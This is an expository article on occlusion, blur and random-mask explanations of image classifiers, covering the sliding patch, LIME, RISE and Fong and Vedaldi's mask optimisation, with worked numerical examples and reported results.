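# Occlusion and blur-based explanations of image classifiers, and what a limited set of perturbations can show

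## What does it mean to explain a prediction by hiding parts of an image?

Occlusion-based and blur-based explanations are methods for finding which parts of a picture an image classifier's output depends on. The investigator covers or blurs part of the picture, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs. If the output drops sharply, something in the hidden part mattered, but if it barely changes, the classifier could do without that part, at least while the rest of the picture was visible. Researchers have tested neural networks this way since about 2013, on photographs, medical scans and microscope slides.

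An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a number for every class on a fixed list. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, typically returns a thousand numbers. These are usually probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The prediction is the class with the highest number, and the *score* is the number for the class under study.

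A *query* is one run of the classifier on one altered image. Many of these methods need no other access to the classifier. *OCCAM* (2026), which describes a method for explaining classifiers by removing whole concepts from an image, explicitly assumes that the investigator can submit any image and read the scores, but has no access to the network's weights, its gradients (the rates at which the output changes with the input) or its intermediate results. A classifier that can be accessed only in this way is called a black box.

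### Patches, masks and fills

In an invented example, a classifier gives a score of 0.90 for "robin" to a photograph of a robin on a branch, 224 pixels on each side. A 7 by 7 grid cuts the photograph into 49 *patches* of 32 by 32 pixels, and each patch is shown or hidden as a unit. Hiding one pixel at a time would take 50,176 queries, and according to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), such a test can take up to several hours per image. Patch size is a compromise because a large patch may hide several features at once, while very small ones give noisy and unstable estimates, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, points out. Patches need not be square. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into "super-pixels", connected areas of similar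 pixels, and greys them out.

A *mask* m gives every pixel the value 1 if the pixel stays and 0 if it goes. Something has to take the place of the hidden pixels, because the network expects a complete image. That replacement is the *fill*: a constant grey, random noise, a blurred copy of the photograph, or content from a generative model. (Some papers call it the baseline or masking value.) A mask together with a fill makes a *perturbation*, and the perturbed image is

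x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·fill

with the multiplication carried out pixel by pixel. Where m is 1, the second term vanishes and the original pixel remains. Where m is 0, only the fill is left. Values in between mix the two, so a pixel with m = 0.3 keeps 30% of its original colour. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used this form for constant and noise fills. For blur they let the mask control how strongly the image is blurred at each point, which gives the same picture as pasting in pieces of a blurred copy when the mask holds only zeros and ones.

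With the photograph, the grid and the fill fixed, the classifier's score is a function of the set of visible patches. We write v(S) for the score when only the patches in the set S are visible, and D for the full set of 49 patches. Then v(D) is 0.90, and v(∅) is the score of an image made entirely of fill. The function has a value for each of the 2⁴⁹ possible sets, more than 500 trillion.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) builds a general theory of methods that explain predictions by hiding features. It uses functions whose output may depend only on the features left visible. Filling the hidden part of an image with grey meets this condition, but blurring it does not, because each blurred pixel is an average of the pixels it is supposed to replace. A large object such as a mountain remains recognisable after blurring.

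A *heatmap* condenses some of the values of v into one number per patch or pixel. The simplest method, used in Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 occlusion test, hides one region at a time and records the drop in the score. If hiding the patch with the robin's eye lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75, that patch gets 0.15. The number is negative if hiding the patch raises the score. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) hides squares to explain networks that predict judgments of image authenticity, and shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue.

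Each heatmap shows the evidence for one class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran ResNet50, a convolutional network from 2015, on a photograph of two birds. The network gave 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". Their map for "person" showed most of the evidence on the left-hand bird.

### Keeping only a region, or hiding only a region

Suppose the robin's head fills four of the image's 49 patches. An investigator can keep those four and hide the other 45, or do the reverse. The prediction counts as preserved if its score is at least 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher score.

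With only the head visible, the score is 0.70. The head is therefore a *sufficient region*, meaning that it keeps the prediction, at the stated threshold and with the stated fill, when everything else is hidden. A *necessary region* is one whose hiding changes the prediction while everything else stays visible. The head is not necessary, because with only the head hidden, the orange breast and the outline of the body still give a score of 0.80. A region S is sufficient if v(S) ≥ 0.5 and necessary if v(D∖S) < 0.5, where D∖S is everything outside S, so a region is necessary exactly when the rest of the image is not sufficient. In this photograph, the head and the rest of the image are each sufficient, so neither is necessary.

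A region can also be necessary without being sufficient. In another photograph, leaves cover half the bird. Hiding the breast lowers the score to 0.20, so the breast is necessary, but the breast alone on a grey canvas scores only 0.10, because an orange patch without the rest of the bird could be many things. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues more generally that a small sufficient set, or a small necessary one, may leave out some of what a model uses.

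These definitions depend heavily on the threshold. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, start from a weaker criterion, under which a region is sufficient if the original class still ranks first, whatever its score. For a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with a score of 0.6, they found a very small sufficient region with a score of 0.04. That can be the highest score among a thousand classes, but few people would accept it as the same prediction, so they also define regions that must retain a chosen fraction of the original score.

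"Necessary" can also mean different things. When Kelly and Chockler hid a region around the muzzle of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 changed its answer to guenon, another monkey, so the region was necessary under their definition. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses a stricter definition, under which removing the region must bring the output close to the model's average output when all the features have been replaced. A region can therefore meet the first definition but not the second if hiding it changes the label but leaves some evidence for the original class.

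A region is sufficient, in the sense used here, if the classifier gives the same label when everything else in the image is hidden. It may not give that label when more of the image is visible. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 classified an image as "ladybug" with a score of 0.46, and gave the same label for a subset of the pixels alone. When they restored a few more pixels from the same image (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another), the label changed to "eft", a young newt.

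If revealing more of an image never overturned a classifier's prediction, every necessary region would overlap every sufficient one. Otherwise, hiding the necessary region could leave a sufficient one visible and the prediction unchanged, so the hidden region would not be necessary. Kelly and Chockler prove that this overlap is guaranteed for such classifiers. The guarantee does not hold for real image classifiers, where a necessary region and a sufficient region may have no pixel in common.

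### Three choices in every method

Covert and colleagues found 26 explanation methods, for images and other data, that remove features and measure the effect. They argue that each method is defined by how it removes features, which model output it studies, and how it summarises the results.

For images, removal means choosing what to put in place of the hidden pixels. The output is usually the score of one class, but it can also be the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true label. CXPlain, for instance, sets features to zero one at a time, as the occlusion test does, but records the loss instead of the score. The summary turns the values of v into a form a person can understand, either one number per patch or a selected region.

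| Method | Removal | Output studied | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, by Zeiler and Fergus | zeros | score | drop when one region is hidden |
| CXPlain | zeros | loss | change when one region is hidden |
| RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues | zeros | score | average score over random masks that keep the pixel |
| LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues | default colour, such as grey | score | weights of a simple additive model |
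| Meaningful perturbation, by Fong and Vedaldi | blur | score | small region whose removal gives a low score |

The choice of summary alone can reverse a conclusion. Hiding the robin's head, treated as one unit, lowers the "robin" score from 0.90 to 0.80, a drop of 0.10 that makes the head look unimportant. Revealing only the head on a grey canvas raises the score from 0.01 to 0.70, a gain of 0.69 that makes it look decisive. Both results come from the same classifier, photograph and fill. When two heatmaps disagree, it is worth checking whether they measure the same thing before calling either of them wrong.

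Most of the choices can be combined freely. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the longer version of their paper, Covert, Lundberg and Lee built and compared more than 60 new methods by combining parts of existing ones. They also trace the reasoning behind these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which involves comparing two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributing the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Covering part of an image is an attempt to construct such a pair, and how well it works depends on the fill. A grey square hides part of the image but also adds a new shape, so the two images differ by more than the removal.

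### Why people use these tests

Most of these methods are attractive in practice because they work on any classifier. Occlusion, RISE and LIME need no gradients and do not depend on the architecture, so an outside auditor can apply them to a commercial system that only returns scores. The same test also runs unchanged on networks of different designs. Fong and Vedaldi's method also hides parts of the input, but it is not black-box because it uses the network's gradients to search for masks.

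Hiding parts of an image can also expose a classifier that gives right answers for bad reasons. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a possible network that detects cows by the grass around them. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the grass would score poorly against outlines drawn by people, but a test on the classifier itself can reveal that it relies on the grass. Fong and Vedaldi found a real case in GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", their method highlighted the spoon but not the jar of sauce. They checked manually and found that covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar. They guessed that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the pictures they looked at.

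Classifiers commonly rely on the background of an image, and a body of research examines this. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) collects some of the results, including that classifiers reached up to 93% accuracy on background regions without any clinical content, and that in six of eight agricultural datasets they did better than chance on patches that were mostly background. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies the keep-only test under controlled conditions. Its training images carry a planted cue, such as a coloured patch or a tint, and the test images show either the object alone or the cue alone against a uniform mean background.

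Newer architectures also use the background to classify images. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) covered the labelled objects in ImageNet photographs and checked which classes five pretrained networks still detected in the uncovered background. He read these classes from each network's last internal layer, so this is not a black-box test, but the covering is the same. In 25% to 38% of the images, depending on the network, at least one background location still gave the correct class. For "basketball", the rate was 96% or higher in three transformer-based networks, apparently because the players and court were enough to identify the class.

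Karjauv also found a reason to be careful with such figures. In one image, the mask itself seems to have produced the apparent evidence that the model relies on context. The image was a photograph of a garden spider, and ResNet-50 correctly labelled the web "spider web". When he covered the spider, parts of the web changed to "garden spider". He then used a generative model to paint the spider out of the picture, and the web went back to "spider web". When he put the same mask on this edited picture, which had no spider to hide, the label changed to "garden spider" again. Changing the mask's colour made no difference. This is a single image, and he has no explanation for the result.

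Hiding parts of an image cannot reveal some of the features a classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the prediction.

Each explanation concerns one image and one model. The robin's head is sufficient in that photograph for that network, but it may not be in the next frame of the same bird. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter for one prediction may not matter for the model overall, and vice versa, so they suggest examining a varied selection of explained predictions before trusting a model. Results also do not carry over from one network to another. When Kelly and Chockler ran ResNet50, MobileNet and a Swin transformer on the same ImageNet pictures, the sufficient set of pixels was considerably larger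 for MobileNet than for the other two.

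## How do sliding patches and random masks produce a heatmap?

The oldest of these methods hides one part of the image at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier identifies an object from the object itself or from its surroundings. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet 2012, then covered different parts of test images with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed.

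### The sliding square

In its usual present form the test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the complete image and note the score.
2. Put a grey square in the top left corner, run the classifier again, and subtract the new score from the original one.
3. Move the square to the right by a fixed step and repeat. At the end of the row, go back to the left edge and move down by one step.
4. Write each drop at the position of the square's centre, and enlarge the resulting grid of numbers to the size of the image.

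In the notation above, the number for a square covering the pixels P is v(D) − v(D∖P). *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same scan and a 2014 variant that uses a patch of random pixel values instead of a grey one.

Zeiler and Fergus mapped the remaining probability of the correct class rather than the drop, so low values mark the important places. A second map shows the most probable label for each position of the square. In one of their three published examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the label changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They concluded that the network locates objects. Three photographs are weak evidence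 for a general claim, and the later work on backgrounds described above shows that classifiers often use the surroundings too.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check their method for picturing what the network's internal units respond to. In the car photograph, the strongest unit in the fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. A picture of what one strong unit responds to can therefore be a poor guide to what decides the prediction.

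They also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared the resulting changes in the network's internal activity across the dogs. Lower scores meant more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, covering an eye or the nose gave scores between 0.067 and 0.079, compared with 0.107 for covering random places. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared. They suggested that this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

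The number of queries in a scan depends on the image size, the patch size and the step. A 64-pixel square that stays inside a 224-pixel image and moves in steps of 8 has (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, so the scan takes 21 × 21 = 441 queries, plus one for the complete image. Petsiuk and colleagues used these settings when they compared their own method with occlusion. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses a 29-pixel patch and a step of 3, which gives a 66 × 66 map and takes 4,356 queries.

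### Patch size, step and shape

A smaller step gives more values but not necessarily finer detail. With a 64-pixel square and a step of 8, neighbouring squares share seven-eighths of their area, so their values tend to be similar and the map looks smooth. Halving the step to 4 raises the number of queries to 1,681, but each value still measures the effect of covering a 64-pixel square, which is about 8% of the picture.

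Patch size matters more, and the right size depends on the object. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on an empty background and scanned it with patches of five sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels across, the maps for the 5-, 17- and 29-pixel patches were blank. The classifier must have relied on the ball, the only object in the picture, but each patch left enough of it visible to recognize. When the ball was only 19 pixels across, the highlighted area was a square that grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. An investigator who does not know the size of the relevant feature can choose a patch that is too small or too large.

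The same thing happens on ordinary photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen scanned 1,000 ImageNet images with the same five patch sizes, using ResNet50, and measured the rank correlation between pairs of maps. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.40 and varied widely from image to image. Both papers kept the step at 3 throughout, so neither measured the effect of changing it.

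Small changes in patch size usually have little effect on the heatmap. Bansal and colleagues compared a 53-pixel patch with patches of 52 and 54 pixels and got nearly identical maps. But when they used the maps to draw a box around the object, the accuracy of the boxes varied by about 10% of its average. Turning a heatmap into a region that either includes or excludes each pixel can magnify differences too small to see.

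The classifier may also react to the shape of the hidden area. In the tennis ball test, the square in the map was the outline of the patch, not of anything in the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen found that a grey patch lowered the score even well away from the object, which left a broad blob around the object in the map. When a 53-pixel grey patch lay outside the object's bounding box, the probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when a generative model filled in the patch.

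In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) raise this worry in general terms. When the score drops, it is unclear whether the cause is the loss of the hidden region or the unfamiliar look of the masked image. They ran the sliding test with 64-pixel squares on ResNet50 and two vision transformers. Their alternative uses fewer masks, chooses their positions with the network's gradients, and applies ordinary image changes, such as colour shifts, to each masked picture. It performed well with 256 masks, but with 32 changed versions of each masked picture, it needs 8,192 runs of the network on masked images, compared with 441 for the simple scan above.

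For tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends repeating the test with several mask sizes and checking whether the map stays the same. It also warns that squares of solid colour don't resemble real tissue and can distort the result. The paper is a narrative review with no new measurements, but the evidence from the tennis ball and the 1,000 photographs supports its advice on mask size.

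Even a well-chosen patch is limited because it hides only one place at a time. If a photograph contains two robins and either would be enough for the prediction, hiding one changes nothing because the other is still visible. Methods based on random masks can reveal such cases because they hide several regions at once.

### LIME: a linear formula fitted to random masks

LIME first divides the image into superpixels. Its default algorithm for this is Quick-Shift, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). The choice of algorithm matters because superpixels are the only units the explanation can use. If a superpixel contains both the robin's beak and a piece of the branch, no later step can separate them.

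Next comes the sampling. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, the program picks at random how many superpixels to keep, then which ones, and greys out the rest. Each sample is a list z of ones and zeros, one entry per superpixel. The program queries the classifier on the corresponding image, records the score f(z), and repeats this many times. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts the scores from the lists:

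g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

The weight w₁ is what the formula adds to the score when the first superpixel is visible, and the other weights work the same way. The program chooses the weights to minimise the sum, over all samples, of

π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The bracket is the formula's error on one sample. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less weight to errors on samples further from the original image. D is the distance between the sample and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. This weighting is the "local" part of the method's name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations.

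Finally, the formula may use at most K superpixels. The program selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, then refits the weights of those that remain. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 when they explained predictions of Google's Inception network, and showed the superpixels with positive weights. In 2016 one such explanation took about ten minutes. The limit keeps the picture readable, but a superpixel can get a weight of zero just because ten others mattered more.

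A linear formula gives each superpixel one weight, whatever else is visible, so it leaves out interactions, which can be large. If the robin photograph is divided into just the head and everything else, the four scores given earlier are 0.90 with both visible, 0.70 with only the head, 0.80 with only the rest, and 0.01 with neither. The head adds 0.69 when the rest is hidden and 0.10 when it is visible. A fit that includes a constant term and counts all four images equally gives the head a weight of 0.395, the average of the two. It predicts 1.05 for the complete photograph, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.16 for the empty canvas.

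The weight also depends on the kernel width, which sets how much each altered image counts based on its distance from the original. Suppose that images with one region hidden count half as much as the complete photograph, and the empty canvas a tenth as much. The head's weight then falls to 0.22, although the classifier and its four scores are the same. If the empty canvas hardly counts, the weight approaches 0.10, the drop an occlusion test would record. So a LIME weight means little unless the kernel width is known.

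Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image. They propose measuring how well the formula fits the samples it was fitted to and showing the user the result. This check is sensible because the formula in the robin example misses every score by about 0.15. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that the weights do not change continuously with the image, so two almost identical photographs may get noticeably different explanations.

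LIME's heatmap also depends on which random samples it draws. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the factor π to make LIME fairly robust to this randomness. Agarwal and Nguyen tested this by running LIME five times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 500 new samples each time. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.57 with 50 superpixels and 0.16 with 150, so with 150 the order of importance was close to arbitrary. LIME's default is 1,000 samples, and more samples should help, but both 500 and 1,000 are a tiny share of the 2⁵⁰ masks possible with just 50 superpixels.

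Agarwal and Nguyen trace part of the problem to the grey fill. In their test of 100,000 masked images made from 200 photographs, the classifier labelled about a fifth as "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. Many masked images scored near zero for the original class whichever superpixels were missing. Such samples contain almost no information about which superpixel matters, so the fitted weights depend on chance.

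The number of superpixels also has large effects. Bansal and colleagues found that changing it moved one average accuracy score about 130 times as much as changing the random seed. The seed affects any single map more than this ratio suggests, because random differences largely cancel out in an average over many images. The pathology review recommends reporting the segmentation, kernel width and sampling settings, and repeating the run to check whether the ranking stays the same.

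### RISE: the average score when a pixel is visible

RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, also uses random masks but doesn't fit a formula. It defines a pixel's importance as the average score over random masks that leave that pixel visible. If the score tends to be high when the robin's beak is visible, the beak gets a high value.

Let I be the image, M a random mask, and f(I·M) the score after multiplying the two pixel by pixel, which sets the hidden pixels to zero. The importance of pixel λ is the expected score on the condition that λ is visible:

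S(λ) = E[ f(I·M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

An expected value is a sum over all possible masks m, each weighted by its probability:

S(λ) = Σ f(I·m) · P[M = m | M(λ) = 1]

By the definition of conditional probability, the second factor is P[M = m and M(λ) = 1] divided by P[M(λ) = 1]. The joint probability is zero for a mask that hides λ and simply P[M = m] for a mask that shows it. Since m(λ) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, it equals m(λ) · P[M = m] in both, and so

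S(λ) = (1 / P[M(λ) = 1]) · Σ f(I·m) · m(λ) · P[M = m]

Nobody can run the classifier on every mask, so RISE estimates the sum by the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing N masks at random and averaging:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M(λ)])) · Σ f(I·Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

The program multiplies each mask by the score it produced, adds up the results, and divides by the number of times a pixel is expected to be visible. Because it doesn't divide by the actual count, a pixel that happens to be visible slightly more often than expected gets a slightly inflated value.

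Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switching each cell on with probability one half. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly, and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction. Interpolation avoids sharp edges, and the offset keeps the cell boundaries from always falling in the same place. They don't switch pixels independently because a 224 by 224 photograph would have 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks, and they note that such fine speckle can change a classifier's score for reasons unrelated to the content.

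After the blending, mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The derivation above assumed that each pixel is either visible or hidden, but the program dims pixels and weights each one by its mask value. The final map looks smooth and has a value for every pixel, but the masks vary on a scale of about 32 pixels, so fine detail in the map is not very reliable.

Petsiuk and colleagues settled by trial on 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet50. The larger number requires about 18 times as many queries as the 441-query scan. RISE did better than both the sliding square and LIME on the paper's deletion and insertion metrics, which track the classifier's score as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 assigned some probability to "cow", and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.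 Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that black sheep were rare in the training data.

The RISE paper acknowledges that the method takes a lot of computation and that its maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects differ in size, because a few thousand masks only approximate the full average. In some of the failures it shows, the map highlights the important features but also marks spots all over the background as important. Three repeated runs gave almost the same average deletion and insertion scores, but this is weak evidence that any single map is stable, because Bansal and colleagues found with other methods that individual maps can change a good deal while the average over a dataset barely changes.

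### What one number means in each map

The table compares the methods on the two-region robin photograph, using the four scores given above. The linear fit weights all four images equally, and RISE shows each region half the time. The last column gives the value of an additional region that has no effect on the score, such as a patch of empty sky.

| Map | What the number is | Head | Region with no effect |
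|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | drop in the score when only this region disappears | 0.10 | 0 |
| Linear fit, as in LIME | weight of the region in a formula fitted to many masks | 0.395 | 0 |
| RISE | average score over masks that show the region | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the last column, RISE gives irrelevant sky a value of 0.60 because that is the average score of the masks that show it. Only the amount by which the head's high value exceeds 0.60 is therefore evidence about the head. If every pixel in a RISE map has a high value, the photograph may just be easy to classify. In occlusion and LIME maps, by contrast, zero is a natural reference point.

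RISE and the linear fit rank the regions in the same order if the masks switch every region on or off independently with equal probability and all samples count equally. Under these conditions, a region's RISE value is the overall average score plus half its regression weight, which for the head is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. LIME as published differs from this setup in its distance weighting, its way of drawing samples and its limit of K superpixels, and RISE differs in its soft, shifted masks.

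The occlusion drop can be qualitatively different from both the linear fit and RISE, because it only compares images that are almost complete. Suppose the photograph with two robins scores 0.90 whenever at least one bird is visible and 0.01 otherwise. The linear fit gives each bird a weight of 0.445. RISE gives each bird 0.90 and the sky 0.68. The sliding patch gives 0 for each bird and for the sky, as long as it never covers both birds at once.

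## How does optimisation find the region to blur or to keep?

An optimisation method starts from one mask and repeatedly changes it, using each result to choose the next change, until it finds a small region with a large effect on the score. In the sliding test and RISE, by contrast, the investigator chooses the masks before seeing any scores. Fong and Vedaldi published the best-known optimisation method in 2017 and tested it mainly on GoogLeNet. In their opening example, blurring one region of a photograph lowered GoogLeNet's score for "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

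### Two objectives

Optimisation needs an objective, which is a formula that gives every mask a number. The best mask is the one with the lowest number. To find the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, Fong and Vedaldi minimise

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f(x′)

The sum in the first term is the hidden area, and the second term is the score of the perturbed image. Hiding one more pixel adds λ to the first term. Without this penalty, blurring the whole picture would often minimise the objective.

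The preservation objective reverses both terms. It looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high:

λ · Σm − f(x′)

Here the sum is the visible area, and the minus sign means that a high score lowers the total. In the terms defined earlier, the deletion objective is used to look for a small necessary region, and the preservation objective for a small sufficient one. Fong and Vedaldi mix the two when they describe parts found by deletion, such as the face of a Pekinese dog, as "minimally sufficient". Deleting the face shows that it was necessary for a high score, but not that it would be sufficient alone.

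The best mask depends on λ. Suppose the robin covers 12 of the 49 patches, 4 of them for the head, and that hiding the whole bird leaves a score of 0.05. With λ = 0.01 per patch, hiding nothing gives a total of 0.90, hiding the head gives 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84, and hiding the bird gives 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, so the best of the three masks hides the bird. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.90, 1.20 and 1.25, and the best mask hides nothing.

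Fong and Vedaldi mostly hide pixels by blurring them. If m = 1 means that a pixel is kept, the width of the blur should be σ₀(1 − m), which is zero for a kept pixel and σ₀ for a fully hidden one. The 2017 paper gives the width as σ₀·m, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps and reverses the convention in the paper's formulas for constant and noise fills. Fong and Vedaldi set σ₀ to 10, enough to blur a photograph heavily.

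### Gradient descent on the mask

There are far too many masks to try them all. Fong and Vedaldi therefore let every mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to ask how the objective would respond to a tiny change in each value. For the deletion objective, one step of plain gradient descent is

m ← m + γ(λ − ∂f/∂m)

where γ is the step size and ∂f/∂m is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel becomes more visible. If the rate is greater than λ, the pixel is worth hiding and its mask value falls. If the rate is smaller, the pixel comes back. One backward pass through the network gives the rates for all the pixels at once, so a step costs little more than a few queries, however many pixels there are.

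Older gradient maps compute the gradient once, on the original image, to show how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Fong and Vedaldi point out that for a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, this gradient is w whatever the image contains, so every photograph would get the same map. Their method recomputes the gradient after every change to the mask, so if hiding the robin's head makes its breast more important, later steps can take that into account.

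### Masks that fool the network

The objective contains only the score and the hidden area, so any change that lowers the score while hiding little of the image counts as a success, even if the object is still clearly visible. Fong and Vedaldi found that their first masks often lowered the score in this way. In a photograph of a cup of espresso, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of the cup, and the score for "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000. In a photograph of a maypole, the mask left the pole visible and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky, and the score fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000. These masks reveal a weakness of the network, but they do not show what it normally uses to recognise coffee or a maypole. Constant and noise fills caused the problem more easily than blur because they can create sharp contrasts.

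Fong and Vedaldi use three remedies:

- The search adjusts a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, which the program enlarges eightfold to 224 by 224 pixels and smooths. There are then 784 values to adjust instead of 50,176, too few to draw fine swirls.
- A total-variation penalty makes differences between neighbouring mask values expensive. It adds up the cubes of these differences, so a sudden jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while four steps of 0.25 cost only 4 × 0.0156 = 0.06.
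- Random jitter shifts the image and the mask against each other by up to three pixels at every step. A pattern that works only in one exact position then loses its advantage.

The standard search runs for 300 steps, with λ = 0.0001 and a weight of 0.01 on the total-variation penalty. It starts from the smallest circle in the centre of the image that removes 99% of the difference between the original score and the score of a fully blurred image.

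No single remedy guarantees a clean mask. According to its printed settings, the maypole example already used the final method's total-variation penalty, with the same weight of 0.01, but marks still appeared in the sky. That example used a constant fill, so switching to blur may have helped as much as the penalty. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an overview of methods for large vision models, still describes the same combination of a coarse mask, a smoothness penalty and random variation.

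### Testing a mask with boxes

Because the mask is an edit to the image, an investigator can check it with further edits. In a photograph of a pickup truck, contrastive excitation backprop, a rival method that traces the evidence for a class back through the network's layers, had highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi boxed out the bumper, the score for "pickup" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. A box based on their own mask lowered it to 0.018. So the bumper did not support the prediction while the rest of the truck was visible. The comparison favours their mask a little, since the mask comes from a search for whatever lowers the score most, and it covers only one truck.

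In the chocolate sauce example, boxing out the spoon lowered the score from 0.610 to 0.015, while boxing out the jar lowered it only to 0.351.

In a broader test on 5,000 ImageNet images, they smoothed the masks further, converted them to zeros and ones, and filled the masked regions with a constant value, noise or blur. The scores fell quickly with all three fills, although the search had used only blur. This is fairly good evidence that most of the masks hid something the network needed and did not depend on one delicate pattern.

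Once each image has a mask, researchers can compare groups of images. Fong and Vedaldi compared the mask values around the eyes with those around the feet in 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes. On average, the eyes mattered more in every class. The difference was large for tigers and very small for bison. The method did poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the two penalties.

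### Fixing the area

The weights in the objective have no natural values. A score, an area and a degree of smoothness are different kinds of quantity, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the trade-off between them has no clear meaning. Different weights give different masks, and there is no obvious way to compare them. They therefore fix the share of the image that the mask may keep, called a, and look for the mask of that size with the highest score:

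m_a = argmax f(x′), over smooth masks with area a

The method repeats the search for several areas and reports the smallest one at which the score reaches a chosen threshold. Within each search, all masks have the same area, so they differ only in score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, likewise lists as an advantage that the mask no longer depends on a delicate choice of λ.

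Fixing the area can also find regions that no value of λ would return. Suppose the best 4 patches of the robin photograph score 0.70, the best 8 score 0.72 and the best 12 score 0.88. A penalised search maximises the score minus λ for each visible patch. Under this penalty, the best 8 patches beat the best 4 only if λ is below 0.02/4 = 0.005, and they beat the best 12 only if λ is above 0.16/4 = 0.04. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the penalised search never returns the best 8 patches, but a search with the area fixed at 8 patches can.

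The number of visible pixels is hard to control by gradient descent, because a count changes in jumps. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values and compare them with the sorted values of a mask that contains only 0s and 1s and keeps the required area. For a mask of five pixels that should keep 40%, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. It reaches zero only when exactly two pixels are fully visible and three are fully hidden. They give the penalty such a large weight that the area comes out almost exactly right, so the precise weight has little effect on the mask.

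The masks must also be smooth, which rules out the finest artefacts. Fong and colleagues smooth them by taking a weighted maximum over each pixel's neighbourhood, so a value of 1 stays at 1 and the mask fades gradually around it. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with an average of its neighbours, which would pull a fully visible pixel next to hidden ones below 1.

In their main experiments, on the 2014 network VGG16, they searched for masks that keep 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. Each search started with the whole image visible and ran for 1,600 steps, so the six searches take 9,600 steps in total. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% or so of the image scored higher than the whole photograph. Here f is the network's raw class score, before it is converted to a probability, and the threshold is that score for the original image.

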